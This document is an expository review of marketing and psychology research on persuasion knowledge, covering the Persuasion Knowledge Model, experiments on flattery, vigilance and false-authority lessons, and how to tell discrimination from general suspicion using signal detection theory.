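# Recognizing persuasion tactics as a defense: what the persuasion knowledge model and its tests show

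## What persuasion knowledge is and how it could protect people

Persuasion knowledge is what a person believes about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to respond to them. The term comes from marketing research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had left out this knowledge, and they described how people build and use it. Most earlier research had taken the persuader's perspective and studied which messages win agreement, while Friestad and Wright focused on how the recipient interprets the attempt. Researchers have since applied their model to areas including advertising, pricing, personal selling, corporate good works and voice assistants.

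If people resist a tactic once they recognize it, then schools, banks and consumer agencies can protect them by teaching them the tactics. But it is uncertain whether people do resist, since a person can name a tactic and still fall for it. The lessons may also make some people so suspicious that they turn away honest sellers and real charities, and learning about one tactic may not help at all against another.

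Suppose a man tours a gym, and the saleswoman offers to waive the $90 joining fee if he signs up today. Researchers call him the target, the person being persuaded. The agent is whoever the target thinks is doing the persuading. That is probably the saleswoman, though he may decide it is the owner, who wrote her script. The one-day offer is a tactic, a way of influencing a target that can be reused for many products, claims or requests. A furniture store can use the same tactic, and so can a fraudster selling shares in a nonexistent gold mine.

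### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

In the model, a target brings three kinds of knowledge to an encounter. Topic knowledge concerns the thing on offer. The man knows what other gyms nearby charge and how rarely he used his last membership. Agent knowledge concerns the persuader. He guesses that the saleswoman earns a commission, and he noticed that she told him without being asked that the pool closes every August. Persuasion knowledge concerns persuasion in general. He believes that one-day offers exist to stop people from comparing prices, and that this one will probably be back next month.

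The agent has three matching kinds of knowledge. In *The Washing Knowledge Model*, a paper on customers who suspect companies of feigning support for good causes, Nielsen, Bellger and Siems list them as knowledge of the topic, knowledge of how to persuade, and knowledge of the target. The saleswoman knows her gym, knows that waived fees close sales, and learned during the tour that the man has a bad back and a new job. The roles can also switch. If he asks her to throw in a free month, he becomes the agent and she becomes the target, and both keep using the same beliefs.

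Friestad and Wright also distinguish the persuasion episode from the persuasion attempt. The episode is the part the target can observe, which here is the tour, the offer and the pen on the desk. The attempt includes everything the target believes the agent is doing to influence him, and it can span several messages, such as last week's flyer and the phone call that will come on Thursday if he leaves without signing. The man uses persuasion knowledge to infer the rest of the attempt from the episode he sees.

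The three bodies of knowledge can stand in for one another to some extent. Chen Xing points out in *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* that people who know little about the topic therefore rely more on what they know about persuasion. A newcomer who can't judge the gym by its equipment, as a personal trainer could, has to judge it partly by how hard the staff push. Most people who hear an investment pitch likewise can't assess the investment, which is one reason to think that persuasion knowledge might matter more for fraud than for groceries.

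People's beliefs about persuasion cover persuaders' motives and tactics, and the psychological events through which a tactic works. When researchers asked ordinary consumers how advertising works, the consumers talked about attention, emotion and a sense of connection to the product. They thought connection was harder to produce than attention and more important to success. People also have beliefs about which tactics are effective, which are acceptable, and how they themselves can respond.

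The model does not require any of these beliefs to be true. A man who thinks that every smile in a shop is a sales technique has a lot of persuasion knowledge in Friestad and Wright's sense. This definition is reasonable for researchers who want to explain how consumers behave, because people act on their beliefs whether or not the beliefs are correct. It is harder to use for protecting consumers, because having more persuasion knowledge doesn't necessarily make someone better at spotting dishonesty. A study that measures only persuasion knowledge doesn't test that ability.

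Persuasion knowledge is also hard to measure. Nielsen and colleagues, drawing on a 2015 review, distinguish a lasting form, which is the general understanding a person builds up over a lifetime, from a momentary form, which is the part of it that a particular tactic brings to mind. Researchers often measure the lasting form with a questionnaire. A common one asks people how far they agree with statements about seeing through sales gimmicks or understanding salespeople's bargaining tactics. Because people rate themselves, a confident person with poor judgment would score very well. The review found no standard measure for either form, so two studies of "persuasion knowledge" may have measured different things.

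### How people acquire it, and the change of meaning

Young children tend to take a seller's actions at face value, but at around 11 they begin to ask what the seller wants. The evidence on how this develops is thin, even though the subject matters for advertising to children. *The Development of Marketplace Persuasion Knowledge in Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults* (2005), a review, noted that empirical work had been scarce for the previous two decades.

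People keep learning about persuasion throughout adult life, from their own purchases, from watching others, and from the jokes, warnings and news stories about swindles that circulate in their culture. *Consumer Persuasion Knowledge as Dynamic Capability* (2021) treats this knowledge as a capability that consumers keep adapting, and they have good reason to, because agents adapt too. *This Post Is Sponsored*, an article about promotional messages on Facebook, describes how consumers learned to recognize advertisements and became wary of them. Marketers then turned to sponsored content, which looks like something a friend might have posted. A list of tactics therefore goes out of date. Xing makes the same point about research findings, noting that an experiment on a tactic that nobody recognized in 1990 may come out differently once everybody does.

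Friestad and Wright call the central event in this learning the change of meaning. It happens when a person comes to see a feature of a message, or something an agent does, as a tactic. Suppose a salesman tells a shopper that he grew up in her home state, and she takes it as a pleasant coincidence. Later, a car dealer and a window salesman each tell her they have family there. Eventually she decides that salespeople stress what they have in common with customers because it helps them sell. When she next hears such a remark, she sees it as a tactic, and some of her attention shifts from the product to the salesperson and his motives.

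People can recognize a persuasion tactic during an encounter or only afterward. In one study, 36 business students kept a diary of persuasion attempts for six weeks. One student recalled an episode from eighth grade, when an older sister was throwing parties while their parents were away. She invited the student downstairs for a beer and a cigarette, which felt like an honor. Afterward, she pointed out that neither of them could now tell their parents. Only then, too late to decline, did the student understand that the invitation was a way to keep the student quiet. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that people get angrier when they recognize a tactic late than when they recognize it early, because they had let their guard down, whereas they are wary of a car salesman from the start.

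A shopper who has learned that salespeople play up similarity may or may not apply this change of meaning to an advertisement in which a folksy actor talks about small-town life, or to a caller who says he also served in the Navy. Fifteen years after the original article, consumer researchers still listed this as an open question, along with whether expertise gained in shops carries over to dealings with friends and relatives. The answer matters for lessons in tactics, which try to produce a change of meaning on purpose, because the teacher can cover only a few tactics in a few settings.

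### Coping without resisting

The model calls targets' responses to persuasion "coping." Nielsen and colleagues stress that coping is not necessarily negative. It can include accepting an offer as well as resisting one, because targets have goals of their own. The man at the gym wants to get fit without overpaying, and he may also want to be on good terms with people he will see three times a week. If he had already decided to join, he should cope with the one-day offer by taking it and saving $90.

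In interviews and experiments, researchers have found fifteen strategies that shoppers use to handle a persuasive seller. Some are defensive, such as confronting or deceiving the seller, walking out, reading up beforehand, or bringing along a friend who haggles better. Others help shoppers get what they want from the seller. A shopper may test whether a computer salesman knows anything about computers, steer him toward the right price range, or accept his help because it suits them. The same shopper will often switch between the two kinds of strategy within a few minutes.

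Persuasion knowledge can even make a message more convincing. Most studies have treated it as a source of skepticism, but Isaac and Grayson, in *Beyond Skepticism*, ran four studies in which drawing on persuasion knowledge led people to find an agent more credible. The effect appears when the tactic itself is credible. A shopper who thinks about why a company offers a long warranty may conclude that a company with a shoddy product could not afford to offer one. Similarly, work on advertising expense shows that consumers read a costly campaign as a sign that the maker believes in the product, until the spending looks excessive and they begin to wonder what is wrong with it.

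On Friestad and Wright's account, the best lesson is the one that leaves people better able to get what they came for. Refusing everything is a poor way to do that, so a lesson shouldn't be judged by how many refusals it produces, as it would be if coping meant resisting.

### Five tactics

Much of the research on recognition, and most of the teaching, concerns a handful of tactics.

False authority is an appeal to a source who lacks the expertise or position that the appeal relies on. For example, an actor in a white coat recommends a painkiller. The coat makes the actor look like a doctor, but the actor knows no more about painkillers than the viewer does.

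Incremental commitment means winning a small agreement first and using it to obtain a larger one. Psychologists call the standard case the foot-in-the-door technique. For example, a woman asks a coworker for five minutes of help with a spreadsheet. The next week she asks him for an hour, and by the end of the month she suggests that he take over the report because he now knows it so well.

Scarcity is the claim that an offer is limited in number or time. One example is a hotel website's notice that two rooms are left at this price, and another is the gym's one-day waiver. Social proof is an appeal to what other people are doing, as when a barista puts a few of her own dollar bills in the tip jar before the café opens.

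Reciprocity is giving the target something first so that they feel they owe something in return. Lumen Learning, a publisher of online textbooks, gives the example of charities that enclose mailing labels or small toys with their donation requests.

Of these tactics, only false authority is dishonest by definition. There may really be only two rooms left. The other customers may exist and may have chosen well, and the charity that sends the labels may do excellent work. So a target who recognizes a scarcity appeal still knows very little about whether to believe it. The target also has to find out whether the claim is true, which most lists of tactics don't cover.

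### From knowing a tactic to resisting it

Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, judge that the field has studied many effects and now needs more theory to explain them. They suggest borrowing from dual-process theories, which separate quick, automatic judgment from slow deliberation. Whichever theory proves right, knowledge of a tactic leads to resistance only if it comes to mind and the target spots the tactic, judges it unfair, feels personally at risk, and has a better option than complying.

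Most adults could explain the purpose of a one-day offer if asked, but they may not think of it when a gym makes them one. According to the online notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, which summarize a set of experiments by Campbell and Kirmani from 2000, a seller's ulterior motive comes to mind more readily when the target expects one, when the behavior is strongly linked to the motive, and when the target has thought about such motives often or recently. Working out a motive also takes mental effort, and a target who is listening, calculating and making conversation has less to spare than a bystander. Busy targets still notice a glaring motive, but they tend to take the seller at face value when the motive is less obvious. This would explain why people so often see through a pitch aimed at a relative, and it suggests that a swindler who keeps a victim on the phone and in a hurry is less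 likely to be suspected.

**The target spots the tactic.** Even with persuasion knowledge in mind, people still have to recognize a tactic when they meet one, and some tactics don't look like persuasion. In one line of experiments, merely asking people whether they intended to do something changed how likely they were to do it, apparently because people don't see a question as an attempt to influence them. Sponsored posts also depend on people not noticing the attempt. In the original model, people use persuasion knowledge only if they recognize that someone is trying to persuade them. Isaac and Calder have since proposed that people may respond to hidden persuasion through looser associations and general beliefs about the media, without consciously noticing it. Even if they are right, a teacher could hardly count on such a vague response. People can also make the opposite mistake and see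 a tactic in a remark that was only friendly.

**The target judges the tactic unfair.** People judge both whether a tactic is effective and whether it is appropriate. The man at the gym may think the one-day offer is clever selling and not resent the saleswoman for it. He is more likely to resist if he makes what researchers call an inference of manipulative intent, the judgment that the agent is trying to influence him unfairly. Kirmani and Zhu (2007), in *Regulatory Focus and the Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, link this kind of suspicion to less favorable attitudes toward the brand and find that people intent on avoiding losses are quicker to feel it. Because people judge fairness by the method, a pushy salesman with a decent product will trigger this suspicion at once, while a polite swindler who doesn't rush the victim may never trigger it. Distrust doesn't always lead to resistance, either.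 Viewers in one research project recognized emotional advertisements for what they were and rated them less trustworthy than informational ones, but were persuaded by them anyway.

People need to feel at risk to have a reason to use persuasion knowledge, however good that knowledge is. Many people believe that advertising works on others but not on them. Someone who holds this view can learn about false authority and still assume that it fools only gullible people, which is why experimenters who taught the subject tried showing learners that it had already fooled them. The opposite error also seems possible, since a person who feels constantly at risk has a reason to refuse everything.

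**The target has a better response available.** Suppose a caller says that he is from the bank and that a thief is emptying the customer's account. She knows that urgency is a tactic, but also that thieves do empty accounts. If her only choices are to obey or hang up, she may reasonably obey. She needs a third option, such as ending the call and dialing the number printed on her card. On a smaller scale, people sign things because they can't think of a graceful way to leave. The man at the gym could ask the saleswoman to put the offer in writing and hold it until Saturday. Either response does little harm if the other side is honest. The customer can still reach a real bank when she calls back, whereas an impostor would have to talk her out of calling.

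Because a target must get through every step, moderate failure at each one adds up. If a target got through each of the five steps 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, they would get through all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A lesson that made the spotting step perfect and left the rest alone would raise this only to 41 percent. These figures are illustrative, not estimates, and the real steps surely depend on each other, since a person who feels at risk looks harder for tactics. But the example shows why a lesson could produce excellent scores on a quiz about tactics and a disappointing change in what people do.

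### Telling frauds from honest offers

A lesson that gets people through every step and leads them to refuse frauds may still have gone wrong, because they may have begun to refuse everything else too. Discrimination is the ability to reject dishonest appeals while still accepting honest ones, whereas general suspicion is a greater readiness to reject every appeal. Measuring only how often people refuse frauds doesn't show which of the two they have learned.

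An invented example shows the difference. A person considers 200 offers, 100 fraudulent and 100 honest. At first she rejects 50 of the fraudulent offers and 20 of the honest ones. The table shows these results and what she would do after either of two lessons.

| | Frauds rejected | Honest offers rejected | Correct decisions out of 200 | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 50 | 20 | 130 | 0.84 |
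| After lesson A | 70 | 40 | 130 | 0.78 |
| After lesson B | 70 | 20 | 150 | 1.37 |

The last column is a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise. The formula is

d' = z(share of frauds rejected) − z(share of honest offers rejected).

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below its center, so z(0.50) is 0. The other values used are z(0.20) = −0.842, z(0.40) = −0.253 and z(0.70) = 0.524. Before any lesson, d' is 0 − (−0.842), or 0.84. After lesson A it is 0.524 − (−0.253), or 0.78. After lesson B it is 0.524 − (−0.842), or 1.37. A person who rejected frauds and honest offers at the same rate would have a d' of zero, whatever that rate was.

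The formula assumes that each offer seems more or less fishy to the person, and that she refuses any that seem fishier than some limit. Frauds seem fishier on average than honest offers, but the two groups overlap, and d' is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. Lesson A lowered her limit, so she now refuses 20 more frauds and 20 more honest offers. She makes exactly as many correct decisions as before and is more suspicious, but no better at telling the two apart. Lesson B increased the distance between the groups, so she refuses the same 20 extra frauds without refusing any more honest offers.

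A researcher who had tested her only on frauds would have seen a rise from 50 to 70 after either lesson and judged both successful. A test can distinguish the two lessons only if it includes honest offers, preferably ones that use some of the same tactics as the frauds. Otherwise a learner can score well by rejecting anything that mentions a deadline.

The drop from 0.84 to 0.78 is not evidence of a real change, because with 100 offers of each kind, chance alone would move each d' by about 0.2 either way. Even lesson B's gain of about 0.5 would be only suggestive, since it comes from a single person. Studies of real lessons need a fair number of both people and offers to measure discrimination reliably.

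General suspicion can be sensible. If 20 offers in every 1,000 are frauds, lesson A leads a person to avoid 4 more frauds but reject 196 more honest offers, or 49 honest offers for each fraud avoided. That is worthwhile only if falling for a fraud is at least 49 times as bad as missing an honest offer. It probably isn't that bad in ordinary shopping, but it could well be for investment schemes that take a person's savings. A retired man who now gets few calls except fraudulent ones is right to suspect every caller. A d' score can't show whether suspicion is worthwhile, because it leaves out how common frauds are and how much harm each kind of error does.

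Some of the harm also falls on people other than the target. Nielsen and colleagues discuss what the business literature calls greenhushing, in which companies keep quiet about real environmental practices because they fear customers will accuse them of faking them.

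## Experiments on noticing tactics without help

A lesson in tactics has to improve on what people already notice on their own. To study this, researchers stage a sales encounter or show an advertisement without mentioning tactics, then ask participants what they think of the seller or the brand. They change one detail at a time to learn what makes a tactic easier to notice.

### Flattery before and after a sale

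Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, ran several experiments in which a salesperson flatters a customer. They varied how readily an ulterior motive came to mind (its accessibility) by placing the compliment either before the purchase, when it could obviously help close the sale, or after it, when the salesperson had less to gain. They also varied how much mental capacity participants had to spare by giving some the role of the busy customer and having others only observe.

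When the compliment came before the sale, both customers and observers grew suspicious and thought the salesperson less sincere. When it came afterward, customers rated the salesperson as more sincere than observers did. Campbell and Kirmani explain this with a two-stage account of how people judge one another. In the first stage, the customer automatically infers from the compliment that the salesperson is nice. In the second, the customer corrects that impression by considering what the salesperson stands to gain, but a busy customer may skip this stage unless the motive is obvious.

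Customers may have been kind partly because they enjoyed the compliment and didn't want to spoil it, but this simpler explanation is incomplete. The researchers also used priming, which means bringing an idea to mind beforehand, usually through a task that seems unrelated. According to Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, busy customers became more suspicious after a prime about persuasion motives, and a prime about something else could stop even observers from becoming suspicious. Pleasure can't explain the busy customers' change, because the compliment was just as pleasant after the first prime as it would have been without it.

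In another result from Xing's notes, priming people with persuasion motives made them suspicious, but priming them with persuasion tactics in general did not. Perhaps someone who is thinking about flattery as a technique doesn't automatically ask what this particular salesperson wants. The result comes from one kind of encounter, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to doubt that teaching people a list of named tactics will help much if the list leaves out what the persuader wants.

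These experiments measured only how suspicious people were. They can't show whether observers judged the salesperson more accurately than customers did, because there was no fact of the matter about whether the compliment was sincere. The online *Literature Review Note* objects that observers went on suspecting the salesperson even after the purchase, when there was nothing left to sell, so they may have been reading too much into an ordinary pleasantry.

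Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke tested the same change of timing with real purchases. As Lorraine Chan (2006) describes in *Christmas Clerks Beware*, 102 students bought sunglasses at a kiosk in the University of British Columbia's student union. The clerk complimented some of them before they bought and others afterward, saying the sunglasses were great and really suited them. The clerk only made small talk with the rest. All of the students then rated how trustworthy the clerk was. They distrusted the flattering clerk even when the compliment came too late to affect the sale.

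An earlier thesis by Main (2004), *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, compares shoppers in a real shop with people who responded to written scenarios. The shoppers were even less likely to take the compliment's timing into account, and responded only to whether the clerk had flattered them. Main calls this the sinister attribution error, suspecting worse motives than the situation warrants. In another field experiment, the clerk gave a negative opinion before the compliment, which might have made the compliment seem more honest, but shoppers' reactions improved only slightly.

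These results can be reconciled with those of Campbell and Kirmani, whose customers were fairly forgiving about a compliment that came after the sale, because the two teams made different comparisons. Campbell and Kirmani compared customers with observers, while Main and colleagues compared customers who heard flattery with customers who heard none. A busy customer could well trust a flattering clerk more than a bystander does, yet less than the customer would trust a clerk who gave no compliment. On this reading, busy shoppers can still be suspicious but have trouble adjusting their suspicion to the circumstances, and a lesson that only made them warier would not help them adjust it.

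### Vigilance and ambiguous claims

Besides mental load, people's frame of mind can affect whether they notice a tactic. In *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, Kirmani and Zhu (2007) varied this by having some students write down their hopes and aspirations, which puts people in a mood to pursue gains, and others write down their duties and obligations, which makes people more concerned with avoiding losses. The students then saw an advertisement for a fictional digital camera, the Calan, that cited a study in which consumers rated its pictures better than its competitors'.

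The claim had three versions. The most innocent one credited the study to *Consumer Reports*, the product-testing magazine, and named competitors such as Canon and Kodak. The middle version also credited the magazine but compared the Calan only with "the leading brand," which might make a reader wonder which brand was meant. The most suspicious version kept that vague comparison and said Calan had run the study itself. The table shows the 129 students' average rating of the brand on a scale from 1 to 7.

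| Who ran the study, and what it compared | Students who wrote about hopes | Students who wrote about duties |
|---|---|---|
| *Consumer Reports*, named brands | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| *Consumer Reports*, "the leading brand" | 4.41 | 3.23 |
| Calan, "the leading brand" | 2.89 | 3.21 |

The two groups differed only on the ambiguous claim (the middle row), where the students concerned with avoiding losses rated the camera more than a point lower than the others did. Both groups found little to object to in the first version and recognized the tactic in the third.

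Students in both groups wrote down about the same number of thoughts and said they felt about equally involved, so Kirmani and Zhu conclude that vigilance changed the direction of their thinking and not the amount. In a second experiment, students who wrote about duties rated the ambiguous claim as more manipulative than the others did, at 4.57 against 3.30, but they were no more offended by the idea of a company using manipulation. They saw manipulation more readily, though their standards of fairness seem to have been the same.

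The written thoughts are also the best evidence here of what people notice unprompted, because a blank page doesn't suggest the idea of deception as a rating scale from "deceptive" to "nondeceptive" does. In the first experiment, students who wrote about hopes and saw the ambiguous claim averaged 0.17 suspicious thoughts each. Given the spread of the scores, four of the 23 students must have written one such thought and the rest none. The matching figure in the second experiment was six out of 20. Across both experiments, then, fewer than a quarter of these students wrote down any doubt about the claim. Even the 42 students who saw the version in which Calan cited its own study averaged fewer than one suspicious thought each. Some students surely noticed more than they wrote down, but unaided noticing was far from universal, even among students with nothing to do but look at an advertisement.

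Reading a short newspaper article about corporate fraud removed the difference between the two groups. Before the second experiment's camera advertisement, half of the 82 students read about a semiconductor company whose chief executive had invented its profits. The others read about a Volkswagen concept car. Among the gain-seeking students, who wrote about hopes, the fraud article lowered the average rating of the Calan brand from 3.55 to 2.42. Among those who wrote about duties, the ratings were 2.03 without the article and 2.46 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain-seeking students were evidently able to doubt the claim, but did not do so until they had a reason.

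The article had nothing to do with cameras or advertising, so it gave the students no information about whether Calan was honest. Suspicion also spreads when people have been deceived themselves. In *Suspicious minds*, Ray (2007) describes experiments by Darke and Robin Ritchie in which a deceptive advertisement made people distrust later advertisements, including those from other companies, and the distrust was still present 24 hours later. Both results could easily be examples of the last section's lesson A, in which a person rejects more frauds but also more honest offers.

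Kirmani and Zhu's third experiment comes closest to testing this. They asked 115 students how manipulative they found six claims about the camera. Three were plain descriptions, such as that it had 4 megapixels, and three were more ambiguous, such as an offer of a free carrying case to anyone who bought within two weeks. Students who had read the fraud article rated the ambiguous claims as more manipulative (4.80) than students who had read about the Volkswagen did (4.16). The two groups rated the plain claims 3.76 and 3.49, which the researchers treat as no difference. They conclude that suspicion affects only the ambiguous claims.

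The evidence for this is thin, though it would be good news for anyone who wants to make people warier. The ratings rose by 0.64 for one kind of claim and 0.27 for the other, and with about 30 students in each group, the true increases could easily be equal. The duties exercise produced a similar result, with increases of 0.70 and 0.49. It is also unclear whether the students were right to single out the ambiguous claims, since a company that promises a free carrying case may send one. The camera didn't exist, so the claims about it were neither true nor false, and the students' doubts can't be scored as correct.

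### When noticing a tactic raises trust

Isaac and Grayson, whose experiments found that drawing on persuasion knowledge can also help the seller, began by asking more than 400 consumers about 20 common advertising and sales tactics. Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017) describes the two surveys. In one, people scored each tactic on six favorable and six unfavorable traits. In the other, they chose the word that best suited each tactic from a list of 12. According to the journalist Zach Schonbrun, 13 of the 20 tactics drew favorable responses. People most trusted promises to match a competitor's price or to give a full refund. "Limited time" offers and comparisons of a product to something unrelated, such as a precious jewel, ranked near the bottom.

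In one later experiment, online participants saw an advertisement for headphones. Beforehand, the researchers told some of them to consider why a company might have chosen its advertising approach, and told the others to think about what they look for in headphones. When the advertisement quoted good reviews from industry experts, the people thinking about the approach liked it more than the others did. When it used testimonials from paid actors, they did not like it more than the others did. The instruction gave participants some help by pointing them toward the advertiser's reasons, but it didn't tell them which tactic to look for or to be wary of it.

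In a later paper, Isaac and Grayson argue that researchers have often prompted persuasion knowledge by mentioning deception and manipulation, which biases participants toward its skeptical side. If an experimenter reminds people that advertisers mislead them, and they then trust an advertisement less, the reminder itself may have caused the drop in trust. Kirmani and Zhu's fraud article is open to this criticism, but their first experiment isn't, because it contained no such reminder.

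In the headphone experiment, people used their knowledge to favor one type of tactic over another, but a swindler can choose a type that people trust. Grayson suggests that consumers may find price matching credible because it is easier to check than whether a celebrity really drinks a certain coffee. That makes sense for a local shop, but a fraudulent website can also promise a full refund or quote an expert who doesn't exist. A customer who stops to think about why a company would offer refunds might even come away more confident in it. Similarly, the *Consumer Reports* study in the camera advertisement reassured students who had no way to look it up. Knowing that expert reviews are usually a good sign doesn't protect people from false authority unless they also check the expert.

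### Results across the whole literature

Most studies have nonetheless found that persuasion knowledge works against the seller. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2021), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of earlier studies, usually finds more coping responses and less favorable evaluations of what marketers do, though the findings vary considerably. The effect is usually in the same direction when the help comes from a label. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, found that disclosures made attitudes toward the brand less favorable.

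The experiments above suggest some reasons for the variation. The same knowledge can greatly change how a target rates a seller or have no effect, depending on how obvious the seller's motive is, how busy the target is, and the target's frame of mind. When the target trusts the tactic, the knowledge can improve the rating. An average across these conditions would be a poor guide to any one of them. The lack of a standard measure may also explain some of the variation.

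In a second meta-analysis, *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, Eisend and Tarrahi (2022) studied where persuasion knowledge comes from. They related its levels in 162 separate data sets from 140 papers to advertising spending. Persuasion knowledge rose with spending up to a point and then fell, in an inverted U. The rise makes sense because every advertisement is a chance to practice. The fall is harder to explain, but people who see a great deal of advertising may stop paying attention to it, or heavy spending may pay for subtler methods that are harder to learn from.

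Nobody assigned amounts of advertising at random, so places and periods with heavy advertising may differ from others in ways that also affect what people know. Since persuasion knowledge includes mistaken beliefs, moderate advertising may not make people any better at spotting dishonesty. Still, the result casts doubt on the hope that people will learn all they need from exposure alone.

In their 2025 review, Isaac and Calder call the field's applicability to traditional media advertising a major strength. They want researchers to also study content marketing, in which a company publishes useful or entertaining material to attract customers. The lack of such research is a serious gap in what we know about unaided noticing. The students who saw the Calan advertisement knew it was an advertisement, and the sunglasses buyers knew that the clerk was there to sell sunglasses. They had to notice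 a tactic, but they already knew that someone was trying to persuade them. A person reading a helpful article about back pain published by a mattress company has to notice both. So does anyone who gets a friendly message from a stranger who will bring up an investment three weeks later. The laboratory results probably overstate how often people would notice a tactic in such cases.

### Distrusting the seller and buying anyway

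Nearly all the outcomes so far are opinions. Campbell and Kirmani measured how sincere the salesperson seemed, and Kirmani and Zhu measured how much students liked a camera that none of them could buy. People who think badly of a seller probably often buy less, but a poor opinion is only a middle step between knowing a tactic and resisting it.

The sunglasses study can't show whether or how flattery affected sales, because every student who rated the clerk had just bought a pair. Students who heard the compliments before buying came away distrusting the clerk, but they still bought, perhaps because they wanted the sunglasses enough to put up with the flattery. Any who disliked the flattery and left without buying gave no ratings. To measure the effect on sales, the researchers would have had to report how many people in each group approached the kiosk and how many bought. News accounts still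 told retailers that flattery does little to clinch a sale, and Dahl's own university ran the story under a headline saying that the ploy won't work.

Comparing people who notice a tactic with people who don't also leaves out people who never encountered it. The *Literature Review Note* makes this point about scarcity. Recognizing a "last chance" offer as a tactic may weaken its effect without eliminating it. Customers who see through the offer may respond to it less than customers who don't, but more of them may still buy than if the seller had made no such offer.

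Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gave people a leaflet from a new department store that praised the readers' sense of style. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, the participants overwhelmingly recognized this as flattery meant to sell clothes. Some chose immediately between a coupon for that store and one for a store whose leaflet hadn't flattered them, while others made the choice three days later. The university's own summary (HKUST, 2010) reports that 54 percent of those who chose immediately took the flattering store's coupon, close to chance, and 80 percent of those who chose later did.

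Chan and Sengupta think that people who discount a compliment keep their first warm reaction to it alongside their corrected opinion, and that the warm reaction lasts longer. They found signs of this in another experiment, where participants given only five seconds per question rated the store and its sincerity far more favorably than participants who could take their time. When the researchers later told people about the store's high prices and limited range, people's considered opinion of it fell, but their quick reaction didn't.

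Another possible explanation is that, after three days, people remembered the flattering leaflet better than the dull one. A free coupon is also a small matter, and people might resist harder with their own money at stake. Still, a researcher who had collected only considered opinions on the first day would have concluded that people who saw through the flattery were unaffected by it. If the effect holds for larger decisions, "sleep on it" is poor advice, at least for customers who forget why the offer seemed suspicious, and they would do better to write the reason down.

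A task unrelated to tactics did reduce the warm reaction. Participants who first wrote about a trait they valued in themselves reacted less warmly afterward, while those who wrote about something they wanted to change reacted more warmly. Chan and Sengupta argue that flattery works because people want to feel good about themselves, so it has less effect on someone who already does.

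## Experiments that teach people to recognize a tactic

In the camera experiments, most of the gain-seeking students wrote down no doubts about a doubtful claim, so a lesson in recognizing tactics could help many such students. In the best-known test of such a lesson, *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini, Rice and Serna (2002) taught college students about false authority. This tactic gave them an advantage over the researchers who had studied flattery and a fictional camera. Because false authority is dishonest by definition, they could show students some advertisements that deserved doubt and others that didn't, and see whether the lesson affected students' responses to the two kinds differently.

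### Two questions to ask about an expert

The lesson took 8 to 10 minutes. Students learned to ask whether a person endorsing a product is a real authority, and whether that person is an expert on the product. They then saw how these questions applied to sample advertisements, some with real authorities and some with false ones. A cardiologist passes both tests when recommending a blood pressure monitor, but only the first when recommending a brand of tires. An actor in a white coat fails whatever the product is.

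The rule doesn't account for real experts who are paid for an endorsement or are wrong. The first question works best when the reader can recognize an impostor, such as a famous actor. A swindler who invents a doctor and a license number will fool a target who doesn't look up the number.

In Experiment 1, 241 students rated how persuasive they found both kinds of advertisements. The table shows their average scores on a scale from 0 to 6.

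| Advertisements | No lesson | After the lesson | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With false authorities | 3.56 | 3.36 | −0.20 |
| With real authorities | 3.24 | 3.69 | +0.45 |

Without the lesson, students found the impostors more persuasive than the experts by 0.32 points, but after it they found the experts more persuasive by 0.33 points. General suspicion would have lowered both scores, so the reversal is evidence that students learned to tell experts from impostors. The lesson also made the advertisements slightly more persuasive overall.

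However, more than two-thirds of the change came from students trusting real authorities more, and the rest came from trusting false ones less. In *Creating Critical Consumers*, Sagarin and Cialdini (2004) acknowledge that they set out to reduce gullibility but found misplaced skepticism far easier to fix. They suggest that people with limited attention will readily use a simple rule for accepting a message, while resisting a message takes more effort. Perhaps the students had also been mildly wary of all advertising, and the lesson made them feel free to believe some of it. For preventing fraud, the main result is the 0.20 fall in trust of false authorities, which is about 3 percent of the scale.

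The students may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, having just learned from them which endorsements were acceptable. Experiment 2 therefore asked some of its questions one to four days after the lesson, in a survey that seemed unrelated to it. Students who didn't connect the survey with the lesson had little reason to try to please the researchers. The survey included new advertisements, and the lesson's combined effect was still detectable.

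The "combined effect" is the change in the gap between the two kinds of advertisement, so it includes both greater trust in experts and lower trust in false authorities. In Experiment 2, there was no reliable fall in the scores of false authorities right after the lesson. The students may therefore have retained mostly a better opinion of real experts, which is useful but isn't a lasting defense against false ones.

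### Showing people that an advertisement fooled them

The effect on false authorities may have been weak because the students didn't think they needed the lesson. In a pilot study, Sagarin and colleagues asked students how much advertisements affected them and other people. The students thought other people were more affected, a belief the researchers call the illusion of invulnerability.

Confidence in one's own defenses can do harm in other settings too. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Albarracín and Karan, 2022) describes research in which people chose articles to read about abortion and euthanasia. Those who trusted their ability to defend their opinions were less likely to choose articles that agreed with them and more likely to change their minds. They overestimated how well their opinions would hold up, but this isn't evidence that they were gullible, since the articles may have given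 them good reasons to change their minds.

In Experiment 3, with 320 students, the researchers compared two ways of dispelling the illusion. They told one group that people like them were vulnerable to false authorities. They had another group judge an advertisement with a false authority, then explained the trick, so that the students could look back at their answers and see that they had found the advertisement convincing without asking who was in it. Two control groups got neither treatment.

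| Group | Persuasiveness of false authorities |
|---|---|
| First control group | 3.31 |
| Second control group | 3.18 |
| Told that they were vulnerable | 3.00 |
| Shown that they had just been fooled | 2.54 |

Telling students lowered the score by about 0.25 from the average of the two control groups, and showing them lowered it by about 0.7. If each group had 80 students and scores typically varied by one point around the group's average, chance would move the difference between two groups by roughly 0.16 either way. The group that was told scored only one to two times that amount below the controls, so telling may have done very little. The group that was shown scored almost three times that amount below the group that was told, which is hard to attribute to chance.

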